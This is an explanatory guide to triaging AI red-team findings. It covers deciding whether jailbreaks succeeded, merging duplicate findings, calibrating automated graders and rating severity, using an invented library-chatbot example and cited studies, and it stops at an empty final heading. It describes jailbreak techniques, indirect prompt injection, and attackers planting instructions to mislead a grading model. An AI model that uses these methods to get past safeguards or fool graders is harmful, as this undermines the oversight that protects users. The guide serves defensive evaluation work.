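# Triage and severity rating of AI red-team findings

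## From a red-team transcript to a decision

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system so that the people responsible for it learn of harmful behaviour before someone exploits it. The attackers can be the developer's staff, hired specialists, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models that run unattended. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. Each attempt produces a transcript, which records what the attacker put in and what the model wrote or did in return.

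After a red team produces a transcript, someone still has to work out whether the attack succeeded, whether the flaw is already on file, how much harm it could do, and whether it should delay a release. Triage is the process of answering these questions before anyone starts on repairs. The comparison with hospital triage holds fairly well, since there are more cases than people to treat them and the case that attracts the most attention is often not the most urgent.

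Most attacks target safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, limit who gets access, and run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on only one request. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers across many different requests. Evaluators set different thresholds for this. The testing group FAR.AI, for example, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

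### Attempts, techniques and flaws

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends crime novels, and the librarians have told it never to give away an ending. A tester writes that she is proofreading the new edition of a novel and needs to check the last chapter, and the chatbot names the murderer.

That conversation is one attempt. The technique is to claim a job that would entitle the user to the answer, and the tester could try it on any chatbot. The flaw is in this chatbot, which treats an unverified claim about who the user is as permission to break the rule. A second tester who got the ending by posing as the author's editor would have found the same flaw, but one who got it by asking for a summary of each chapter in turn would have found a different flaw.

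A finding is a flaw that one or more transcripts demonstrate, stated so that someone else can check it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft's AI red team similarly record the attacker's technique and procedure separately from the weakness that the attack exploits, and the weakness separately from its impact. The separation matters because a team can ban a technique, for example by blocking requests that mention proofreading, without fixing the weakness.

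The format of a recorded finding varies. On the platform that *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes, each finding has a severity label, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the target complied, the attacking prompt and the reply, the technique, tags from published security frameworks, and a link to the full conversation. The link is probably the most useful field, because it lets a second person read the conversation and disagree with the rating. The severity label is more of a first guess, because software computes it from the compliance score and the category of the attacker's goal before anyone has considered what a real attacker could do with the reply.

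### More transcripts than readers

The company Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models in open competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 8.5 million red-teaming conversations with 147 models, from 19 challenges since September 2024. Reading them all at one minute each would take one full-time reader about 70 years. According to Gray Swan (2025), a single month-long challenge in spring 2025 drew 1.8 million attempts and produced 62,000 successful breaks. Reviewing only the breaks, at five minutes each, would take the same reader about two and a half years.

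Small teams can now produce a backlog too. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes one operator who gave an AI agent its goals in plain language and had 674 executed attacks about three hours later.

The number of qualified readers has not grown to match. Almost anyone can recognise an insult, but judging whether a set of chemical instructions would work takes expertise. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that only subject experts can accurately judge outputs in medicine, in cybersecurity or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Large exercises therefore tend to give the first reading to a grader, a language model or classifier that labels transcripts in place of a human rater, and save the experts for what is left. Much of triage is deciding how best to use the experts' time.

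How often a behaviour turns up in red-team transcripts is an unreliable guide to how serious it is, because the findings depend heavily on what the organisers asked for. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the written instructions to the attacker changed. Attack success rates (the share of attempts that a stated test counts as successful) were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they spelled out definitions of harm. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human testers is an open question. Still, a behaviour that fills half the transcripts may be rare in real use, and one that nobody asked the testers to look for may not appear in the transcripts at all.

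### The order of the steps

Software security has dealt with a similar flood of reports for decades, and AI triage borrows much of its vocabulary. A finder reports a vulnerability to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has taken such reports since 1988. CERT/CC describes a process in which an analyst validates the report, ranks it against the others and passes it on for repair. The finder normally keeps the vulnerability private for a limited embargo while the vendor prepares a fix, and a public advisory follows (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

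Teams usually confirm AI findings, merge duplicates, classify, reproduce, rate, and rank what remains, and then fix or escalate it. A surprising result late in the process can send them back to an earlier decision. To see how this process works, suppose the library's testers produce 200 transcripts and a grader flags 40 of them as successes.

Confirming a finding means checking whether the attack really worked. In six of the 40, the chatbot opens with "Of course!" and then only praises the book. In four more it names the wrong character. That leaves 30. Real exercises can lose far more than a quarter at this point. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, then had a panel of five other models re-read every apparent success. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five agreed.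 In one campaign of 4,346 attempts, the panel upheld just 15.5% of what the first grader had flagged. The confirmed success rate was 7.7%, which implies that the first grader's rate was close to 50%. In another campaign the panel upheld 93.8%, so no single discount would have corrected the raw numbers in both. The strictest panel member rated 20% of the cases harmful, and the most lenient rated 66.5% harmful. The panel re-read only flagged transcripts, so it could not catch harmful answers that the first grader had missed.

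A successful attack can also need no fix. For example, Anthropic says it does not try to stop users from extracting its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) because it publishes them.

The next step is to count flaws instead of transcripts. Of the library's 30 confirmed successes, 23 rely on a claimed job and seven on chapter summaries. In one of the 23, the chatbot gave away the ending and then also named the reader who had borrowed the book. So there are three findings, and one transcript supports two of them. Without this step, the engineers would get 30 tickets, fix the same flaw several times, and quite possibly close the ticket with the borrower's name as a duplicate.

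A published jailbreak count alone does not show how many repairs a model needs. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026) reported 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had built its attacks by combining about 60 publicly documented techniques. The 448 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 are bad news for its developer, but they could come from a much smaller number of underlying weaknesses.

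Classifying a finding means deciding what type of harm it involves, which determines who is competent to judge it. Franco uses ten categories with 55 subcategories, from hate speech to child safety. Sorting findings by the attacker's goal is an easy mistake. The library's testers were trying to get spoilers, so sorting by goal would put the loan disclosure under spoilers, and nobody who handles privacy would see it.

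Someone then runs the attack again. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that ordinary security vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, while AI harms are less so because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. At the library, 20 repeats give 18 successes for the claimed job, 20 for the chapter summaries and two for the loan disclosure. A team that skips the repeats doesn't know how often the attack works. It also cannot tell later whether a fix worked, because a flaw that appears in one run out of ten will stay hidden through 20 runs about 12% of the time even if nothing has been fixed.

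A team rates a flaw by how bad the consequences would be if somebody exploited it, and uses the ratings to rank which flaw to deal with first. If the team skips the rating, it ends up ranking flaws by whatever is easiest to see, such as the number of transcripts or how shocking the text is.

The last step is to choose between an ordinary repair and escalation, which means passing the finding to someone with authority to delay, restrict or stop a release. The spoilers can go to whoever maintains the chatbot. The loan disclosure should go to the head of the library, who can switch the chatbot off this afternoon. If it goes into the ordinary queue instead, the chatbot will still be disclosing readers' names next week, even if every step was done well.

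### Severity and priority

Severity is how bad the consequences are if someone exploits a finding. Priority, which people often confuse with severity, is the finding's place in the queue. It depends on severity, but also on how likely exploitation is, how often the behaviour occurs in real use and what the fix costs. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on software bugs and alerts, treats severity as one criterion for ranking, alongside urgency, cost and relevance. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) makes a related distinction, stating that the base score in CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, measures severity, not risk.

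*CART* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming pipeline, shows how a team can get from one to the other with arithmetic. The pipeline scores each failure from 1 to 5 on severity, on blast radius (roughly, how far the damage spreads) and on reproducibility, and adds a confidence between 0 and 1. The risk score is a weighted sum:

risk = w₁ × severity + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × reproducibility + w₄ × (5 × confidence)

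The weights are zero or greater and add up to 1. Thresholds then turn the score into a review priority from P0, the most urgent, to P3. Here are invented scores for the library's findings, first with four equal weights of 0.25, then with 0.7 on severity and 0.1 on each of the other three.

| Finding | Severity | Blast radius | Reproducibility | Confidence | Risk, equal weights | Risk, severity-heavy |
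|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endings revealed to users who claim a job | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.25 | 2.9 |
| Endings revealed through chapter summaries | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.75 | 2.7 |
| Another reader's loan disclosed | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.75 | 4.1 |

The privacy problem ranks last with equal weights, behind two kinds of spoiler, but first with the second set of weights, even though the chatbot is the same in both columns. *CART* deliberately leaves the weights to the user, and suggests that a consumer product might give more weight to severity and a repeated audit more to reproducibility. That seems reasonable, but it means much of the decision depends on four numbers that somebody chose beforehand.

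The confidence term looks more doubtful. Confidence in the loan disclosure is low because nobody has yet checked whether the name belongs to a real reader or the model made it up. The formula moves the finding down the queue because of that uncertainty, but a sensible librarian would take it as a reason to check today. The formula also has no term for how much work a fix would take, so it can set the order of review but not, by itself, the order of repairs.

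### A flaw in the product, a capability of the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish models from systems, and a finding can belong to either. The library's chatbot is a system made up of a language model that a company trained, the library's instructions and a connection to the lending database. The loan disclosure depends on that connection, so the librarians can remove the flaw by cutting the connection, without changing the model. The chatbot's susceptibility to claims about a user's job may well come from the model itself, in which case a bookshop that uses the same model has the problem too. Other models may also share it. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks in Gray Swan's competitions also worked on other models.

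A capability, by contrast, is what the model can do once its safeguards are out of the way. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability, to show how the same capability can receive different ratings. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something nobody else had, and the rating would be serious. If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same vulnerability, the attacker gains nothing because every scanner already detects it, and the rating drops to the bottom of the scale. The ratings differ because the baseline, the tools and information that attackers have anyway, has changed. The attacker's gain beyond that baseline is called uplift.

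A flaw with this bottom rating still needs handling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a similar draft scale, stresses that zero does not mean harmless, as Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*; such a flaw goes to ordinary policy enforcement and security ratings. When a jailbreak gives real uplift, blocking it fixes the flaw but leaves the capability in the model, where another jailbreak could reach it.

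## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Many transcripts are hard to judge because people who test AI models mean at least four different things by a successful attack. On the loosest definition, an attack succeeds if the model does not refuse. A company checking its own product may instead ask whether the model broke one of the company's rules. Other testers count only harmful content, whether or not it breaks a rule, and the strictest also require the content to be correct and complete enough to use.

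The same reply can count as a success under one of these definitions and a failure under another. For the invented replies below, suppose that the murderer in the novel is the doctor, and that the library's written rules cover endings but not loans.

| Reply | No refusal | Rule broken | Harmful | Correct and usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of course!", then praise for the book | Yes | No | No | No |
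| "I'm sorry, I can't reveal endings", then advice to proofread the doctor's confession | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ending, told to someone who has already finished the book | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The name of the last borrower | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The apologetic reply reveals the ending, but a tester who searches for apologies would record it as a failed attack. The reply that gives the borrower's name is the worst of the four, even though it breaks no written rule.

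*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a fake news example that different scoring methods can judge differently. A model under attack makes up a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story isn't true. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a success because it finds none. A safety classifier may or may not, depending on whether its list of harms includes misinformation. A person would probably judge the headline harmless.

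Searching for refusal phrases takes almost no effort, which helps to explain why people still do it. But the 37-phrase list that Wan and colleagues tested includes "never" and "is not", so a set of working instructions that warns the reader never to skip a step would count as a refusal. In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark that addresses the opposite mistake of counting "empty jailbreaks", which give no real help, as successful attacks. As *CART* summarises their argument, the reply must give meaningful help with the harmful request, not just avoid refusal language.

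Checking whether a response gives meaningful help is much harder than checking whether it contains an apology. A programmer can judge whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about a country they know nothing about. Even correct content may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere, so uplift needs a separate judgement.

### Eight graders on the same replies

Most published work does not develop its own definition of a successful attack. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on an earlier paper's definition or on whatever the grading model counted as harmful.

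To see how much this matters, they had eight graders judge the same 2,080 replies. The graders were a phrase search, three classifiers and GPT-4o with four different grading prompts. The replies came from giving 520 harmful requests to two small open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under each of two attacks. One attack adds an automatically optimised string of characters to the request, and the other edits the model's internals to suppress refusals.

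One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies to the added-string attack by hand, using a criterion fixed beforehand. For weapons or hacking, any steps towards the goal counted as success, even if they would not work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm. The human labels therefore mix two of the definitions above, which is a judgment call, though it seems defensible.

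The researcher found 48 successes. The table gives results for six of the graders, calculated from the misses and false alarms that Wan and colleagues report. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it does not flag.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase search | 85% | 97.3% | 60% |
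| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 94% | 98.0% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 99.4% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 95.5% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 67% | 98.4% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 81% | 99.2% | 83% |

Agreement among the eight graders was high mainly because most of the replies were easy to grade. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but 918 of those were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes.

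The choice of grader could also change which model looked safer. The human labels gave similar attack success rates, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2 at 4.4% and Llama-3 at 1.9%, although that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation reversed the order, with Llama-2 at 3.5% and Llama-3 at 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 successful attacks that asked Llama-3 for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the researcher did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

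Some of the disagreement was more reasonable. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o prompt treated it as parody. Both readings make sense, but only the parody reading is relevant to whether the model produced fake news.

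The exact error rates probably will not apply to newer models, and one person supplied the human labels. Still, every grader ranked the attack that suppresses refusals far above the other. A careless choice of grader seems unlikely to hide a very large difference between two attacks, but it can easily create or hide a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

### How a grader reaches a verdict

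Setting up a grader starts with a rubric, a written statement of what counts as success. The library's rubric might say that a reply succeeds if someone who has not read the book could now name the murderer, and fails if the name is wrong. For each transcript, software combines the rubric, the attacker's request and the model's reply into a prompt for the grading model. The grader returns a structured verdict, with fixed fields that other software can read, such as a score, a reason and a quotation from the reply.

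A threshold then turns the score into a yes or no, and the choice of threshold can change the reported success rate more than threefold. When Wan and colleagues counted any score of 3 or more out of 5 from one GPT-4o prompt as a success, the attack success rate was 4.6%. When they counted only a 5, as some published work does, the same scores gave a rate of 1.3%.

The team calibrates the grader before relying on it by running it on transcripts that people have already labelled and counting its misses and false alarms. The results may lead the team to reword the rubric or move the threshold. During the campaign, people should keep reviewing a sample of the verdicts, because new attacks can produce replies unlike any in the calibration set.

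*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes using calibration to choose a grader. Three expert annotators labelled 100 pairs of requests and replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and agreed 95% of the time. The researchers then picked an early version of Llama Guard from six candidate graders because it raised the fewest false alarms. The candidates are now out of date, but the procedure still makes sense. Its main weakness is the small test set. On about 50 failed attacks, a grader with 95% specificity should raise two or three false alarms and one with 99% should raise one or none, so the less specific grader could easily look better by chance.

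*CART*, the automated pipeline whose risk formula scored the library's findings, includes its full grading prompt. The grader must decide whether the reply "reveals a safety vulnerability or capability gap" and fill in more than a dozen fields at once. These include whether the model failed and the formula's four inputs: severity, blast radius, reproducibility and confidence. The grader must also give its reason, quote its evidence and write a safe reply.

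The grader needs only one call per transcript, and the evidence it quotes makes the verdict easy for a person to check. But its reproducibility score is a guess, because it has seen the attack work at most once. The library could learn how often the loan disclosure appears only by repeating its attacks. In the *CART* experiments, this guess makes up a fifth of the risk score.

The grader also lacks the information it needs to rate severity and blast radius. Both depend on who uses the product and what it connects to, but the prompt includes only the test and the reply. The prompt defines only the two ends of each five-point scale, so the grader has to decide what a 3 means. A grader that mistakes a parody for a real threat will also tend to give it high severity and confidence scores. These ratings may then seem to be separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same misreading.

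The prompt also defines "failure" very broadly. *CART* counts needless refusals and factual errors as failures, along with harmful help. That is fine for finding all kinds of problems, but the overall failure rate is not a jailbreak rate. A safer design would have one grader decide only whether the attack worked, then rate the severity of confirmed cases using information about the product, and measure reproducibility by rerunning the attacks.

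*CART* checked its grader by having six other models review 282 of its judgments, and they agreed with the pass or fail verdict 98.9% of the time. The review was not fully independent, because all the reviewers were language models and the printed review prompt includes the original verdict, which *CART* acknowledges could have anchored them. In a separate test, seven models graded the same stored prompts and replies, and reported failure rates from 0% to 5.5%. *CART* treats that spread as small, which it is in percentage points, but some graders found no failures where others found several.

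### Replies that mislead graders

Many grading mistakes come from giving too much weight to how a reply begins. Franco warns in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that a single automated grader tends to score a reply higher if it opens with a phrase like "Sure, here is", even when the rest is harmless.

A reply can open with a refusal and still be harmful. Franco read a random sample of replies that his whole panel had judged harmful, and reports that roughly a fifth of confirmed cases open with a refusal, a defence or an educational framing. One reply begins by declining to help with emotional abuse, then gives the attacker a list of manipulation tactics, presented as things "to recognise".

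A person who audits only the first lines would overturn those correct verdicts. Software can make the same mistake if it truncates the reply. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier received only the first 1,500 characters of each reply. Leaving out the request can also cause errors. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, partly because it received only the reply. *CART* lists other known weaknesses of language models as graders, including sensitivity to length and a preference for their own output.

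The attacker can also deceive the grader deliberately, since the attacker writes part of what the grader reads. An attacker paid per success could plant an instruction to mark the attack as successful. A careful team would clearly label the transcript as evidence in the grader's prompt, and include a few transcripts with planted instructions in the calibration set to test whether the grader follows them.

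### Panels and appeals

The original version of Franco's study, published in June 2026, covered attacks on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Three other models (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5) re-judged every attack that the first grader had marked as successful, and an attack counted if at least two of them rated the reply harmful. The panel confirmed 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5.

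Franco later found that one member of this panel had confirmed 99 to 100% of the cases it judged. With one vote nearly guaranteed, an attack needed only one of the other two models to confirm it. He then switched to the stricter five-model panel, and the totals fell to 1,315 and 620.

Based on the survival rates for each campaign in Franco's revised version, the first grader had flagged roughly 5,300 attempts against the two models. The five-model panel upheld about 37% of them. The June panel had upheld about 44%, if it re-read the same attempts. More than half of the apparent successes were rejected under either rule. Across the whole revised study, which adds a third model, Fable 5.1, 47% were upheld.

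Franco kept every vote, so he could also test other rules. On the two types of attack he ran against all three models, the success rate for Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one vote out of five is enough and 1.4% if the panel must be unanimous. Opus 4.8 has a higher success rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes suffice, but a lower one when three or more are needed. Fable 5 is the safest of the three under every rule, so that result is much easier to trust.

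Attacks on agents, AI models that can use tools, are sometimes easier to confirm because an action leaves a trace. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers judged the Gray Swan challenge that drew 1.8 million attempts. They wrote 44 scenarios, each with a goal for the attacker and detailed success criteria. In one, a shopping agent has information that its user is 14, and the attacker has to get it to buy a gun. Automated graders made the initial judgements, and human experts from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ruled on appeals that needed closer review.

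Appeals are a good way to catch successes that a grader missed, since competitors who lose prize money have reason to complain. They are unlikely to reveal failed attacks that were graded as successes, because nobody complains about winning an undeserved prize. When the researchers turned the results into a benchmark, they used another language model with a stricter prompt to check the submissions, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of behaviour and model, which left 4,700 attacks.

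Even with perfect verdicts, a success rate depends on the denominator. The challenge's roughly 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of its attempts, but the paper's average is 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, which can each contain many attempts. In Franco's results, Fable 5 often returned no text, which counts as a failed attack. Under the strongest type of attack, the success rate was 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5, but among attempts that got an answer, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%.

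### When real successes are rare

A grader can be right about nearly all transcripts and still be wrong about most of those it flags. If 1% of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be expected to flag 900 harmful transcripts and 4,950 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
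| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct. The grader wrongly flags just 5% of harmless transcripts, but there are 99 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. On a calibration set that is half harmful, about 95% of the same grader's flags would be correct, so a team that calibrated it that way could greatly overestimate how many of its flags are real.

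Reading 5,850 transcripts at five minutes each takes about 490 hours. Running a second grader with the same error rates on them would leave about 1,060 to read, of which 810 would be harmful, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's. The mistakes will usually be somewhat related, since another language model may well misclassify the same parodies. The second grader also cannot recover the 100 harmful transcripts that the first one missed. Finding those by hand is slow, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about one.

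If the team wants only the overall rate, it can correct for the grader's errors without reading everything. The grader flags a share of the harmful transcripts equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the harmless ones equal to 1 minus its specificity. So:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

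Here the observed rate is 5.85%, so the calculation is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, which recovers the true rate of 1%.

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add to 1, because the grader then flags harmful and harmless transcripts equally often and the flags carry no information. A more common problem is that the team doesn't know the specificity precisely enough. If the true specificity is 95% but the team believes it is 96%, the estimate more than doubles, to 2.2%, and if the team believes it is 94%, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled harmless transcripts, far more than most calibration sets contain.

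The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in the campaign as in calibration. If it doesn't, the corrected success rate can be badly wrong. In Wan and colleagues' results, pooling OpenAI Moderation's error rates across Llama-3 and Llama-2 and then applying the formula to each model gives success rates of 14% and minus 5%, compared with 5.0% and 4.2% from human labels. Most of the false alarms came from the way Llama-3 words its refusals, so the pooled error rates fit neither model. Anyone who uses the formula to compare two models needs a labelled sample from each.

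## Deciding whether two findings are the same flaw

The library's 30 confirmed successes amounted to three findings: the claimed job, the chapter summaries and the loan disclosure. That count depends on the rule for deciding when two findings are the same, and other sensible rules give different totals.

### Four rules for sameness

The simplest rule merges findings if the attackers used the same wording. Software can check this with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character of the text almost always changes the hash. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect harmful add-on instructions for AI agents, starts from 8,414 malicious records. Removing exact copies leaves 7,562, and also ignoring trivial differences such as trailing spaces leaves 7,539. Both checks would still treat two records as different if one used a synonym for a word in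 the other.

A team can instead merge findings that share a technique, so the tester who posed as a proofreader and the one who posed as an editor would count as having found the same flaw. It can also merge findings with the same harmful result, which would group all the leaked endings together. Or it can merge findings with the same underlying cause. A practical test for a shared cause is whether one fix would resolve both findings.

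The rules disagree on pairs like these, all of which differ in wording:

| Two findings at the library | Technique | Harmful result | Cause | Does one fix close both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false proofreader gets the ending in English, and another gets it in Welsh | Same | Same | Probably the same | Probably |
| A false proofreader gets the ending, and another gets a borrower's name | Same | Different | Partly the same | Depends on the fix |
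| A false proofreader gets the ending, and so does a tester who asks for chapter summaries | Different | Same | Different | Depends on the fix |

A team that merges findings by technique would group the disclosure of the borrower's name with the spoilers. The two findings share part of a cause, because the chatbot accepts the user's claimed job in both. But disconnecting the chatbot from the lending database would stop only the loan disclosure.

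If the librarians add a classifier that blocks any reply identifying the murderer, the claimed-job and chapter-summary findings become harder to separate. One update closes both, so a team that merges findings by fix would count one flaw. But the chatbot still believes anyone who claims a job, and an attacker could use that to get something the classifier doesn't look for. Telling the chatbot to ignore job claims instead would have left the chapter-summary attack working. It is probably safer to keep two findings, link both to the same repair, and rerun both attacks afterwards.

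Causes are easier to identify in ordinary software, because a crash happens at a particular line of code. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes an automated system for finding and patching vulnerabilities that treats two crashes as duplicates if they occur at the same place. Crashes in different places can still share a cause, so the system also shows pairs of reports to three language models and merges a pair if two models agree that the reports are duplicates. Merging duplicates can save a lot of work. Herter and Açilan (2025) tested their deduplication method, *GPTrace*, on more than 300,000 crashing inputs that came from 50 known bugs.

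A jailbreak can't be traced to a line of code as a software bug often can, so the closest substitute may be the safeguard that failed. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) assigns 13 evasion techniques to four checkpoints, according to whether a defence examines the input or the output and whether it checks for literal wording or intent. Two techniques that get past the same checkpoint are good candidates for merging, although one checkpoint can have several flaws.

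### How much the count changes

The totals can differ widely, as a large public competition shows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, each with its own harmful action. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In the table, the library column assumes that four of the 30 transcripts are exact copies of others.

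| Rule | Library | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 26 | 8,648 |
| Same technique | 2 | 27 |
| Same harmful result | 2 | At most 41 |
| Same cause | 3 | Unknown |

The library's two techniques and two results are different pairs of groups, and neither total equals the number of causes.

The competition's 8,648 successes exclude exact copies only within the same model and scenario, so a text that broke five models counts five times. The figure of 27 techniques also depends heavily on judgement. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the participants' strategies into nearly 1,000 clusters, then used a language model and manual inspection to shorten the list. Nobody has counted the causes, but Dziemian and colleagues suspect a shared weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. If so, the number of causes would be much smaller than any other number in the column.

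They also looked for attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with minimal changes to the text, and found five groups containing 117 attacks. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who received those as 63 separate reports could waste days on them.

### Clustering transcripts

Comparing every pair by hand is impractical, since even 8,648 successes make more than 37 million pairs, so teams use software to propose groups. The best-documented early example is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the raw conversations.

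A language model first summarises each conversation by answering a fixed question, and the choice of question largely determines what the software counts as the same. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a question about the topic will place different conversations close together than a question about the user's prompting style. A red team could ask what the attacker obtained, which groups transcripts by result, or how the attacker obtained it, which groups them by technique. Asking for the cause is less promising because the transcript usually doesn't contain it.

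Some transcripts demonstrate two flaws, and a single summary may mention only one. In Tamkin and colleagues' checks, summaries failed mainly on long conversations covering several topics, where they left out some requests. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which studies how language models find software vulnerabilities, handles a similar problem by splitting each bundled report into single claims and linking them to the original. In the library example, this would give the borrower's name its own entry before any merging began.

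The next step converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two embeddings roughly measures how different the summaries are.

Clio groups the embeddings with k-means, and the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. K-means places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result always has k clusters, however many distinct behaviours there are. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour.

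Another language model titles each cluster from a sample of its summaries, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy so that analysts can start with broad groups. Tamkin and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran the whole process on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of ordinary conversations in the right broad category, but only 84% of those on harmful topics. They attribute the lower figure partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which also made the artificial conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories. The 84% is more relevant to a red team, and it may be optimistic, because the test had only 18 harmful categories and two jailbreaks can differ in much subtler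 ways than those categories do.

The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, sorting the 1.8 million attempts from Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge would cost about $880, if the transcripts were equally short.

### Clusters in red-team data

Researchers have since used similar methods on attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* plotted embeddings of the successful attacks from the same Gray Swan challenge and found that the cluster for each harmful behaviour split into smaller clusters with different strategies. A broad cluster can therefore group attacks by result while the smaller clusters within it group them by technique, so the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the clusters.

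*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) avoids that problem by clustering twice. Its automated attacker combines a harmful request with a tactic, and the analysis found 14 clusters of successful requests and nine families of tactics. A more aggressive setting of the same attacker produced more successes and 24 clusters of requests, but covered a comparable range of harm categories. The extra clusters were mostly finer divisions of similar material, so they would be poor evidence that the model had become less safe.

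*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a prompt injection contest, uses k-means to sort its attacks into 500 clusters. A language model also labeled attacks by whether they give a direct order or pose as a legitimate email. People checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 198. That is encouraging, but choosing between a few broad types of attack is much easier than deciding whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Published error rates for the harder task still seem to be rare.

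### Technique as a second key

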